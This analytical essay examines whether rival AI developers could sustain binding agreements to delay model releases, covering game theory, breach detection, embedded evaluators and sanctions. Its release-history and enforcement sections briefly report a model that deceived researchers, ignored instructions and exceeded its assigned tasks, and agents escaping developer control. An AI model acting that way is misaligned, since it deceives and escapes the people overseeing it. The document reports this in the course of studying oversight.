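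If an agreement has a fixed expiry date and cheating takes two months to detect, a firm can cheat in the last two months knowing that the agreement will end before anyone responds. If every member expects the others to do this, the threat of ending cooperation no longer deters cheating in the months before either. In theory, the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first day, and the whole agreement fails. A fine that members could still collect after the agreement ended would prevent this, as would an agreement that renewed itself with each new model.

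Waiting might also help a firm recruit. Amodei says that Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If good researchers prefer careful firms, c is higher than an estimate based only on lost sales. thezvi finds the effect plausible but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's hiring, so it supports only a small increase in c.

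### When a lead is too large to punish

The condition so far assumes that the other members can always hurt the cheat once they find out, which is reasonable for an ordinary cartel but may not hold for AI developers. An oil producer that exceeds its quota for two months earns two months of extra income, but its wells are no better than before, so the other producers can still punish it by flooding the market. An AI developer that uses a new model two months early may also build the next model sooner, and the one after that. By the time its rivals respond, it might be so far ahead that their response no longer matters.

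Let q be the probability of that outcome, and suppose that the firm then goes on earning d for good. The condition becomes

δ^L(1 − q) ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

With a two-month lag, the left side is 0.9025 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.6 once q exceeds about one third. Above that value, an agreement that was comfortably stable fails, even though the other firms detect the breach just as quickly. With instant detection, it would still fail once q exceeded 0.4.

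This estimate of the prize is cautious, because a firm with an unbeatable lead would probably earn far more than 16 a month. If it earned 100, the agreement would fail once q passed about 3.6%, so a firm could find early release worthwhile even if it thought a decisive lead very unlikely.

A heavier fine helps only if the winner still has to pay it. Suppose q is one half, the lag is two months, and the prize is again 16 a month. If the members could collect the fine only when the gamble failed, they would need one of about 66 on top of reversion. Money deposited with a third party beforehand would be easier to collect, since a winning firm could not simply refuse to hand it over.

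In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled a race for a single large prize. Two teams develop AI over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a team either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. The teams share earnings of 4 per round, and the team that finishes first receives 10,000. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

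When skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the model produces a dilemma if the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Both teams would then be better off taking precautions, but the population drifts towards skipping them. At lower risks, society also gains from speed, and at higher risks, teams choose safety without any rule. Han and colleagues therefore object to punishing every team that skips precautions, since a regulator seldom knows the risk in advance. They instead let teams promise each other to take precautions and punish only those that break the promise. They report that these promises improved outcomes in all the short races they considered.

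The punishment in this model slows down the team that cheats. This suits a race with one big prize because it takes effect before anyone has won, whereas a fine worth a few rounds' earnings would be trivial next to a prize of 10,000. But real developers have no obvious way to slow a rival's research. In the version where the other team imposes the punishment, that team also slows itself down. The model also has 100 players who copy whichever strategy does best, which poorly describes half a dozen companies run by people who know each other.

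### Is a decisive lead likely?

The best evidence that a lead could grow is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that progress was 1.3 to 3 times faster, with the company's own use of AI probably accounting for about 80% of the speed-up. If one developer gets this speed-up from AI and its rivals do not, its lead widens every month.

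But the rivals have AI models of their own. Suppose B follows exactly the same path as A, two months behind. If progress speeds up, B stays two months behind, but the difference in ability between their models grows. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, A's model can handle tasks about 40% longer than B's. If it doubles every two months, A's can handle tasks twice as long. This lead is decisive only if A can use it to stop B from catching up, for instance by taking B's customers and investors, and METR's measurement does not show whether A could.

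Tech Trenches is sceptical that faster progress inside a laboratory gives customers a better product. The programmer who writes it says he avoided Anthropic's newest model for most of the year, and notes that the gains METR found came mostly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. One programmer's bad experience is little evidence about research speed, but it is a fair reason not to treat a benchmark lead as a commercial one.

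Leads have also been short. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports that soon after its release on 9 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had 65 points from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57.

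This evidence makes a q of one third look high for a two-month head start with today's models. It is weaker evidence about models that can do most AI research themselves, since no company has yet had a lead with such models. An agreement could therefore work for several years and then fail when the firms came to believe that the next model might settle the race, which is also when the public would most need them to wait.

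### Why rivals release too early without an agreement

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) examines when two competing firms would release their models if nothing restrained them. The paper is an unreviewed preprint that Qi marks as preliminary and incomplete.

Both firms start developing at the same time, and their models improve with time, though more and more slowly. The first to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the second gets the rest. If they release together, they split it equally. A firm that releases at time t earns

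e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × its market share,

where r is its discount rate, q(t) is the quality of the model (in Qi's notation, unrelated to the probability above), and v is what that quality is worth to customers.

A firm with no rival would keep improving its model until the return from waiting fell to the discount rate. But if a firm has a rival that plans to release on that date, it can release one day earlier, with almost the same quality, and take the larger share of the market. The rival can then release a day before that. Economists call this preemption. The release date stops getting earlier only when the model would be so poor that a firm does equally well by letting the other release first and selling a better model later to a smaller share of the market.

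In Qi's worked example, where the first firm to release gets 70% of the market, the rivals release at time 0.38, while a firm without competition would release at 2.40. The best date for society is 2.64, counting the harm that an unfinished model causes. The time units are arbitrary, but under the example's formula for quality, the rivals' models reach 32% of their maximum quality, compared with 91% for the firm without competition. Most of the gap between the rivals' date and the best date for society comes from rivalry rather than indifference to harm, so two selfish firms would wait nearly long enough if they could trust each other.

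Qi shows that firms can agree to release later if their promises are credible, but the proof assumes that early release is impossible. In practice, a penalty has to deter it. If both firms have promised to release at 2.40, each expects half the market. By releasing the day before, one of them could get 70%, which is 40% more money for practically the same model, so the penalty must exceed that gain. Qi's appendix understates the temptation because it considers only a firm that breaks its promise by releasing at 0.38, and in this example that firm would earn less than if it had waited.

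In the model, a firm gets the same 70% whether it leads by one day or six months. Real customers do not switch suppliers that abruptly, so a small breach should bring a smaller gain. Qi also finds that firms release earlier when they have more competitors. If a third firm joins the worked example and the two followers split the remaining 30%, the release date falls from 0.38 to about 0.17. That assumes the leader keeps its 70% however many rivals it has, which seems unlikely.

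### Waiting periods and minimum standards

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse. Suppose a firm must announce that its model is finished, stop developing it, and wait before releasing it. The firm that announces first will also release first, so firms will race to announce. Qi argues that they will announce earlier by the full length of the wait, and so release on the same day as they would have without the rule, but with models they stopped improving sooner.

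The model implies the shift to the announcement but not the drop in quality. In the appendix, the wait delays the first and second firms' income equally, so it multiplies both payoffs by the same factor, which cancels when Qi compares them. This leaves the original condition, with the announcement in place of the release. The firms announce on the date when they would otherwise have released, and customers get a model of the same quality after the wait. Qi's algebra gets this result, but Qi then subtracts the waiting period without justification.

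Fixed deadlines, which the model leaves out, could still reduce quality. A developer that must have a product on sale by a certain date, such as a stock-market listing or the start of a big customer's contract, would have to stop improving it 60 days sooner under a 60-day wait. Qi acknowledges that letting the developer keep improving the product during the wait avoids this, but it brings back the problem of testers examining a different version from the one on sale.

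Qi prefers a minimum quality standard. If a firm may not release a model below a set quality, it gains nothing from having a worse one ready. A standard set at the quality reached by date 2.64, the best release date for society, makes both firms wait until then. A weaker standard still helps if it is above the quality competition would produce, but one that is too strict delays useful models for no benefit. Unlike a fixed wait, a standard also lets a firm take extra time when development goes badly.

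This works only if someone can measure the standard. Qi points to the European Union's AI Act, whose technical standards have run late, and notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may do no more than delay release. The standard also binds only in its own jurisdiction, so a firm can release elsewhere first.

The argument's largest weakness is its assumption that a better model is safer, and that a perfectly developed model does no harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose harm comes from mistakes, but not for a model whose danger comes from its skill. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on professional and scientific tests and was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development. If developers spend the extra time making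 their models more capable, waiting could increase the harm. A useful minimum standard would therefore have to measure safeguards separately from capability.

### What the companies released and withheld after 12 September

From 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his first essay, to 4 December, the leading developers released new models rapidly. They had made no agreement about when to release. Their releases therefore show how they behave without a binding promise, and cannot be used to estimate how often they would break one.

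OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after tests in which it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. It then upgraded Sol to version 6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

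The cancellation is evidence that a firm will sometimes wait without any threat of punishment. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions, so releasing this model might have earned OpenAI less than holding it back. Because OpenAI held it back over a defect customers would have noticed, the cancellation is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that worked well for customers but was dangerous to everyone else.

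The gap lasted less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resumed after cutting off their internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. InfoCity adds that the model reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity and that the company responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters.

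Google kept up its pace of releases while OpenAI was regrouping. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. The last was Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The newspaper says Neon replaced Argon, the first of the four. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* instead describes Argon as the family's most powerful model, available only to a limited number of organisations. If that is right, Google was withholding its strongest model from the public while selling three others.

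Anthropic made a similar division with a single model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use the model with strong safeguards as Fable, and approved organisations can use it as Mythos. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale at the same price, $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Each cost less than the model it replaced.

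Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released major models between 9 and 18 November. Qi predicts clusters like this because once one firm is about to release, its rivals hurry to do the same. Qi also cites a similar cluster in November 2025. The timing is consistent with preemption, but the companies may also have been aiming at the same year-end corporate budgets. The dates alone cannot show that any company released a model before it was ready.

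Argon's introduction on 1 October and Neon's release were 48 days apart, so if one developer waited 60 days alone, its new model could be outclassed before it went on sale. If every developer waited, they would release in roughly the same order as before.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training was the clearest case of a company slowing its own work, and it set the company back. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, followed by more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, and Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not regard it as a cost. But Tech Trenches also acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors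 thought of the delay.

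## How a breach is detected and who rules on it

Members of a release-timing agreement can punish a firm only after someone notices it has cheated, and the longer that takes, the larger the fine has to be. How long it takes depends mostly on what the firm promised.

An early public release is the easiest breach to detect because anyone can buy access to the model, and rivals can test it the same day. The firm cannot deny the release, but it might argue that the upgrade is too modest for the agreement to cover.

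Early sales to a few chosen customers are easier to hide, because the developer can require the customers to keep quiet. The secret might last for months among five companies, but probably not among 200. Access can also spread without the developer's consent. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced it.

Internal use of a model leaves almost no public trace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear once METR added data on Anthropic's unreleased models, so a rival watching only the market would have missed it.

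The start of a training run may be the hardest event for outsiders to put a date on. A data centre's electricity use can show that its chips are busy, but busy chips could be training a new model, running small experiments or serving customers. A developer could also describe the first weeks of a run as an experiment.

### Anthropic's unseen November date

Anthropic's delay to pre-training is a promise of this last kind. As Tech Trenches complained, outsiders never saw the original date, and they will not see when training begins either. The best evidence for the delay is still Anthropic's share prospectus, which listed it among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

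That makes it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the delay. But in the prospectus, as Tech Trenches quotes it, Anthropic says only that it had "recently" chosen to wait "for more than a month". This does not establish the November date, and the prospectus was filed too early to show when training started. Shareholders would also have little to sue over if Anthropic secretly started early and got a better model sooner, although a regulator could still pursue a false statement.

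A rival would need to know both the actual date and the planned date, recorded before the company announced any delay. A company could file its training plan with an auditor in advance. The law Amodei proposes could produce a similar record. It would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An inspector could compare the date of each assessment with the company's computer logs.

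### How an embedded evaluator would check a waiting period

Someone must have access to those logs. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any pacing commitment. He wants them to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models.

Suppose a company has promised not to use a new model for capabilities research for 60 days. An evaluator could record when training finished, obtain a list of every computing job that used the model, and examine a sample of the jobs that staff labelled as safety work. Interviews with engineers might reveal work missing from the list. The evaluator could then tell the other members whether the company kept its promise, without revealing how the model works.

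The safety exception would cause the most trouble, because an engineer who asks the model to find faults in training software may make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work during its 14-day wait. It also complains that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the wait or publishing a log of the jobs that used the model. Amodei does suggest that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies.

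He compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. American bank examiners work for a public authority, have a legal right to see the bank's records, and can trigger orders that the bank must obey. Unlike a bank, an AI company chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may see, and they cannot order it to do anything. The evaluators could be more useful to rivals in one respect, because they are supposed to publish their findings, while bank supervisors keep most of theirs confidential.

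Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the six independent researchers Anthropic has let in compare poorly with the whole teams of resident examiners at large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a strong objection to relying on six people to audit an entire AI company. Checking one waiting period is a much smaller job, and six people might manage it if the company keeps good logs.

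### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since September

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

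On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

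SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is better placed to rule against Anthropic because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that developers give METR free use of their models.

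OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and access to researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The assignments are narrow:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.
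- METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The company has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is embarrassing. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The four assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of them has the job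 of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat.

That missing job matters more for a release-timing agreement than the Slack messages do. An assessor studying one training run for a few months could easily overlook early use of a different model, and would have no duty to look for it. METR's position at Anthropic is much closer to what an agreement would need.

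Redactions might be less of an obstacle than they first appear. Anthropic removed many of the most informative findings from METR's November report on how fast its research was accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he adds that the report was separate from the embedded evaluation programme. His argument is reasonable for research methods, but it would be a poor excuse for hiding the date on which a company began using a model.

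### When a capability starts the wait

If an agreement's waiting period starts when a model reaches a certain level of ability, even a perfectly informed evaluator may be unable to tell whether a firm has broken the agreement, because developers define these levels in vague terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons required "meaningful" help to novices making known threats. Microsoft's covered "meaningful uplift" to people with some scientific training, or to experts developing a new threat. Two honest testers could disagree about whether a model's help was meaningful, and a model could reach one company's threshold but not the other's.

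One current example is the threshold in Anthropic's policy for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis. If a rival's waiting period depended on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the two companies could argue about it for months.

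OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, would replace such words with a number. The company reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that could solve long-standing mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the recent model.

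But OpenAI measured these scores on its own unpublished code. Scores are hard to compare across laboratories, as Pachocki concedes, because laboratories use different test data, train on different mixtures of text, and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with −log p adding up to 900 for each. If one developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.90. If the other uses 1,250 shorter tokens, its model scores 0.72. A limit of 0.80 would stop the second developer and let the first continue.

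Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that problem, but an independent tester would still need a secret text that none of the models had seen in training. Even then, as Pachocki acknowledges in Mint's *Explained*, the score would not reflect gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

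The measure has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it registers gains from using the same chips more efficiently. It could serve as an early warning alongside other tests, but it is not ready to be used to decide whether a firm owes a penalty. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date for one.

### Past disputes over safety promises

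Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a document describing the model's tests and limitations, until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google had described the March version as experimental, and it responded to the letter by saying it was meeting its commitments.

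Google's release was public, so it was easy to detect. People disputed whether an experimental release counted and how soon the documents had to follow. The Seoul pledge set no deadline for a model card and named nobody to rule on complaints. Google later published the missing information, which may show that public pressure works, but people had already been using the model for weeks.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out misalignment safeguards that its framework required at that level.

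OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to act independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It maintained it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

OpenAI had written the rule, tested the model and interpreted the result. Its interpretation may have matched its original intent, but a rival that had held back its own model would have had little reason to accept it. An agreement can avoid this problem by giving an outsider the final say on what its terms mean.

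A company can also change its promise before anyone accuses it of a breach. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* complained that the definition was missing. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and later added that the current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised were still missing. In a pact between rivals, no member should be able to amend its obligations without the others' consent.

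### Choosing a judge

An agreement between developers could give the final ruling to the members, a shared auditor, an industry standards body or a government agency.

| Judge | Speed | Independence | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, by vote | Days | Poor, since every voter competes with the accused | Whatever the accused chooses to show its rivals |
| Common auditor | Days or weeks, if already inside | Good only if the accused cannot dismiss it or cut its funding | Potentially the best, but depends on contracts |
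| Standards body | Probably weeks | Doubtful if the largest developers fund and run it | Depends on its membership rules |
| Government agency | Often months, longer if a court must decide | Independent of the firms, but exposed to political pressure | Legal power to demand records |

A vote by the members is fast but open to abuse, because they could rule against a successful rival to slow it down or clear one another to protect themselves. The planned standards body could reduce this risk by appointing outside arbitrators for each dispute, but no such arrangement had become public by 4 December.

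California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows that government enforcement is powerful but slow. The attack happened in July, and the attorney general served an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. A 60-day waiting period would have ended long before a case like this was decided.

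An agency that could issue immediate orders, like the one Amodei wants, would be faster. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much weaker. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hardly any early release would meet that test.

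One auditor shared by all the companies looks like the best first judge for a private agreement. One of the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme uses such an auditor. METR already has people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so one organisation can work with both. However, Reuters reports that the companies have discussed stopping an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from also working at another. They could protect their secrets by requiring a separate team at each company, with a small panel comparing only dates and test results. The auditor would need a fixed term and money from a common fund, so that a firm could not fire it for an unwelcome ruling. An arbitrator could hear appeals while the ruling stayed in force.

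### False accusations and missed breaches

The judge also has to decide how much evidence is enough. In an example with invented numbers, an auditor checks each of five members every month for forbidden internal use. The check catches 95% of breaches but also flags 5% of honest firms, and 2% of firms are cheating in any given month.

Out of 1,000 such checks, 20 involve a real breach, and the auditor catches 19. It also wrongly reports a breach in 49 of the other 980 checks, so only 19 of its 68 accusations, or 28%, are correct. Even if all five members always kept the agreement, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year would be about 95%.

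A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct accusations to about 88%, if the two checks' errors were independent. But nearly 10% of real breaches would go undetected, up from 5%, and the investigation would take longer.

With the payoffs from the previous section, each member loses 4 for every month of open competition. If a false accusation led all five members to race for four months, they would lose 80 in total, before discounting. A firm that cheated undetected for two months would gain only 12. On these figures, the members do better to require strong proof before they all stop waiting. The case for strong proof is weaker if two months of forbidden research could give the cheat a lead that nobody can close.

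Missed breaches also make later ones harder to deter. If the auditor catches only half of all two-month breaches, a fine of 13 has to double to 26 to have the same effect on a firm that cares only about its average return. A false accusation can hurt a firm even if the auditor later clears it, especially just before a share sale. A rival might make one for that reason.

The auditor can reduce both harms by keeping its first response small. When a check flags a firm, the auditor could privately order it to preserve its logs and stop using the disputed model for a week, while the other members continue to wait. An innocent firm would lose a week's use of one model, and a guilty one would have less time to profit from the breach or destroy the evidence.

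## Sanctions that can be applied to a firm that breaks its promise

Once an auditor has confirmed that a member released a model early, someone has to impose a penalty that outweighs what the member gained from the breach. The other members can try to do this, or a supplier, customer or government can. No AI developer has faced any of these sanctions for breaking a release-timing promise to its rivals, because no binding promise of that kind has become public. Developers have faced a few of them for other reasons, and those cases give some idea of how fast each one works.

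### Publicity and expulsion

The members' quickest sanction is to publish the auditor's finding. This needs no court and takes effect the same day, but it hurts the firm only if its customers, staff or investors care.

Companies that broke the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 faced little except bad publicity. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how well 16 companies had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

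A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, so some companies may have kept theirs without saying so. Nobody was assigned to monitor them, and people cannot shame a company for a breach they don't know about. An auditor's ruling would at least stop companies from using the lack of public evidence as an excuse.

Expelling a firm from an agreement to delay releases frees it to release early, which is what it wanted. Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, an expelled AI developer could also keep selling. Expulsion therefore hurts a firm only if members get something valuable that outsiders do not, such as shared test results or a certificate that big customers demand.

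The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, is one body that a developer might not want to leave. Its six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study. This does not show that membership made them keep their commitments, since all six had also signed in the first round and had the longest time to act.

Members could also stop sharing safety research with the defector. They could do this within a day, but the firm most willing to release a model early would then know less about what might go wrong with it. It would be safer to withhold only the research that saves the defector money and to keep sending urgent warnings.

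### Damages for breach of contract

If the agreement is a contract, a firm that kept it can sue one that broke it, or take the dispute to arbitration if the contract provides for that. Arbitration might take months and a lawsuit years. The usual remedy is enough money to put the injured firm in the position it would have been in if the other firm had kept its promise.

The injured party has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty, which would be hard here. Suppose A releases 60 days early, and B's sales over that period are $300 million below forecast. B must subtract the computing costs it saved by serving fewer customers, as well as any losses with other causes, such as a price cut by Google. For customers who would have left for A on the permitted date anyway, B can claim only for the time before that date. If A used the model only for its own research, B may not have lost any sales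 yet. B also cannot recover anything for the extra risk to the public.

The members can avoid most of this by agreeing in advance on the sum a firm must pay if it breaks its promise, which lawyers call liquidated damages. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and the loss is hard to prove. They refuse if the sum is so large that it amounts to a penalty. They reason that contract law exists to compensate people and that punishment is a matter for the state.

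The loss from an early release is hard to estimate, which helps the members up to a point because a court has no exact figure to compare with the one they agreed on. They still need some basis for their figure, such as the sales each lost when a rival launched a new model in the past. A charge for each day of early release is also safer than a lump sum, which would cost a firm as much for one day as for 60.

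The fine needed to deter a breach may still be larger than the loss the breach causes. In the earlier example, a fine of 13 deterred a two-month breach that earned the defector an extra 12. If the other members lost everything the defector gained, 13 would be a fair estimate of their loss. But if the auditor catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to be 26, and a court that compares 26 with a loss of 12 may well call it a penalty.

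English law is more permissive about the sum a contract sets for a breach. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the test is whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. It also upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a car park, although the overstay had cost the operator nothing. Developers could choose English law for their contract and argue that they have a legitimate interest in preventing a dangerous race.

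That choice would not protect them from American competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an illegal restriction of output. In that case, the members could not expect a court to enforce the damages clause, even if they had calculated the sum carefully.

### Forfeiting a bond

With a bond, the defector has to sue, rather than the other members. Each member deposits money with a neutral third party, which pays it out, possibly within days, if the shared auditor certifies a breach. The defector could sue to recover the money but would not have it in the meantime. The suit might succeed, because a court can treat an excessive forfeiture as an unenforceable penalty.

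If each member deposits $500 million that it could otherwise have invested at 8%, the bond costs an honest member $40 million a year even if the account pays no interest, while a defector loses the full $500 million. A developer short of cash could instead pay a bank to guarantee the sum, and the bank would pay when it received the auditor's certificate.

The members also have to decide who gets a forfeited bond. If they share it among themselves, the payment looks more like compensation, but each of them profits when the auditor rules against a rival. Giving it to a charity removes that incentive but makes the forfeiture look more like punishment. Sharing it by a fixed formula is probably better, provided that the members cannot influence the auditor. No AI developer has publicly posted a bond to back a promise about release dates.

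### Suppliers and customers

Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which also sell the developers' models to their own business customers. A cloud company could stop selling a new model within hours, and the developer would lose those sales. Withholding computing capacity could do more damage, because it would slow the developer's research as well as its sales, which few contractual sanctions could do.

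The supplier needs a contractual right to cut off the developer, or it will itself be in breach. It also needs an incentive to do so. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell its models, so either would lose money by cutting it off. Google also competes with Anthropic, so few people would trust its motives if it did.

A customer can stop buying from the firm. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop certain limits on their military use. Although the dispute was not about release dates, it shows that a large buyer can act against a developer very quickly. The buyer may also do so for reasons that members of a safety agreement would dislike. In this case, the government was punishing a company for keeping a restriction.

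US competition law usually lets a supplier acting alone choose whom to serve. But rivals who agree to cut off another firm, or who persuade their suppliers to do it, may be organising an illegal boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers said they were fighting piracy, but the Court objected to a private group making its own rules for an industry and holding its own trials.

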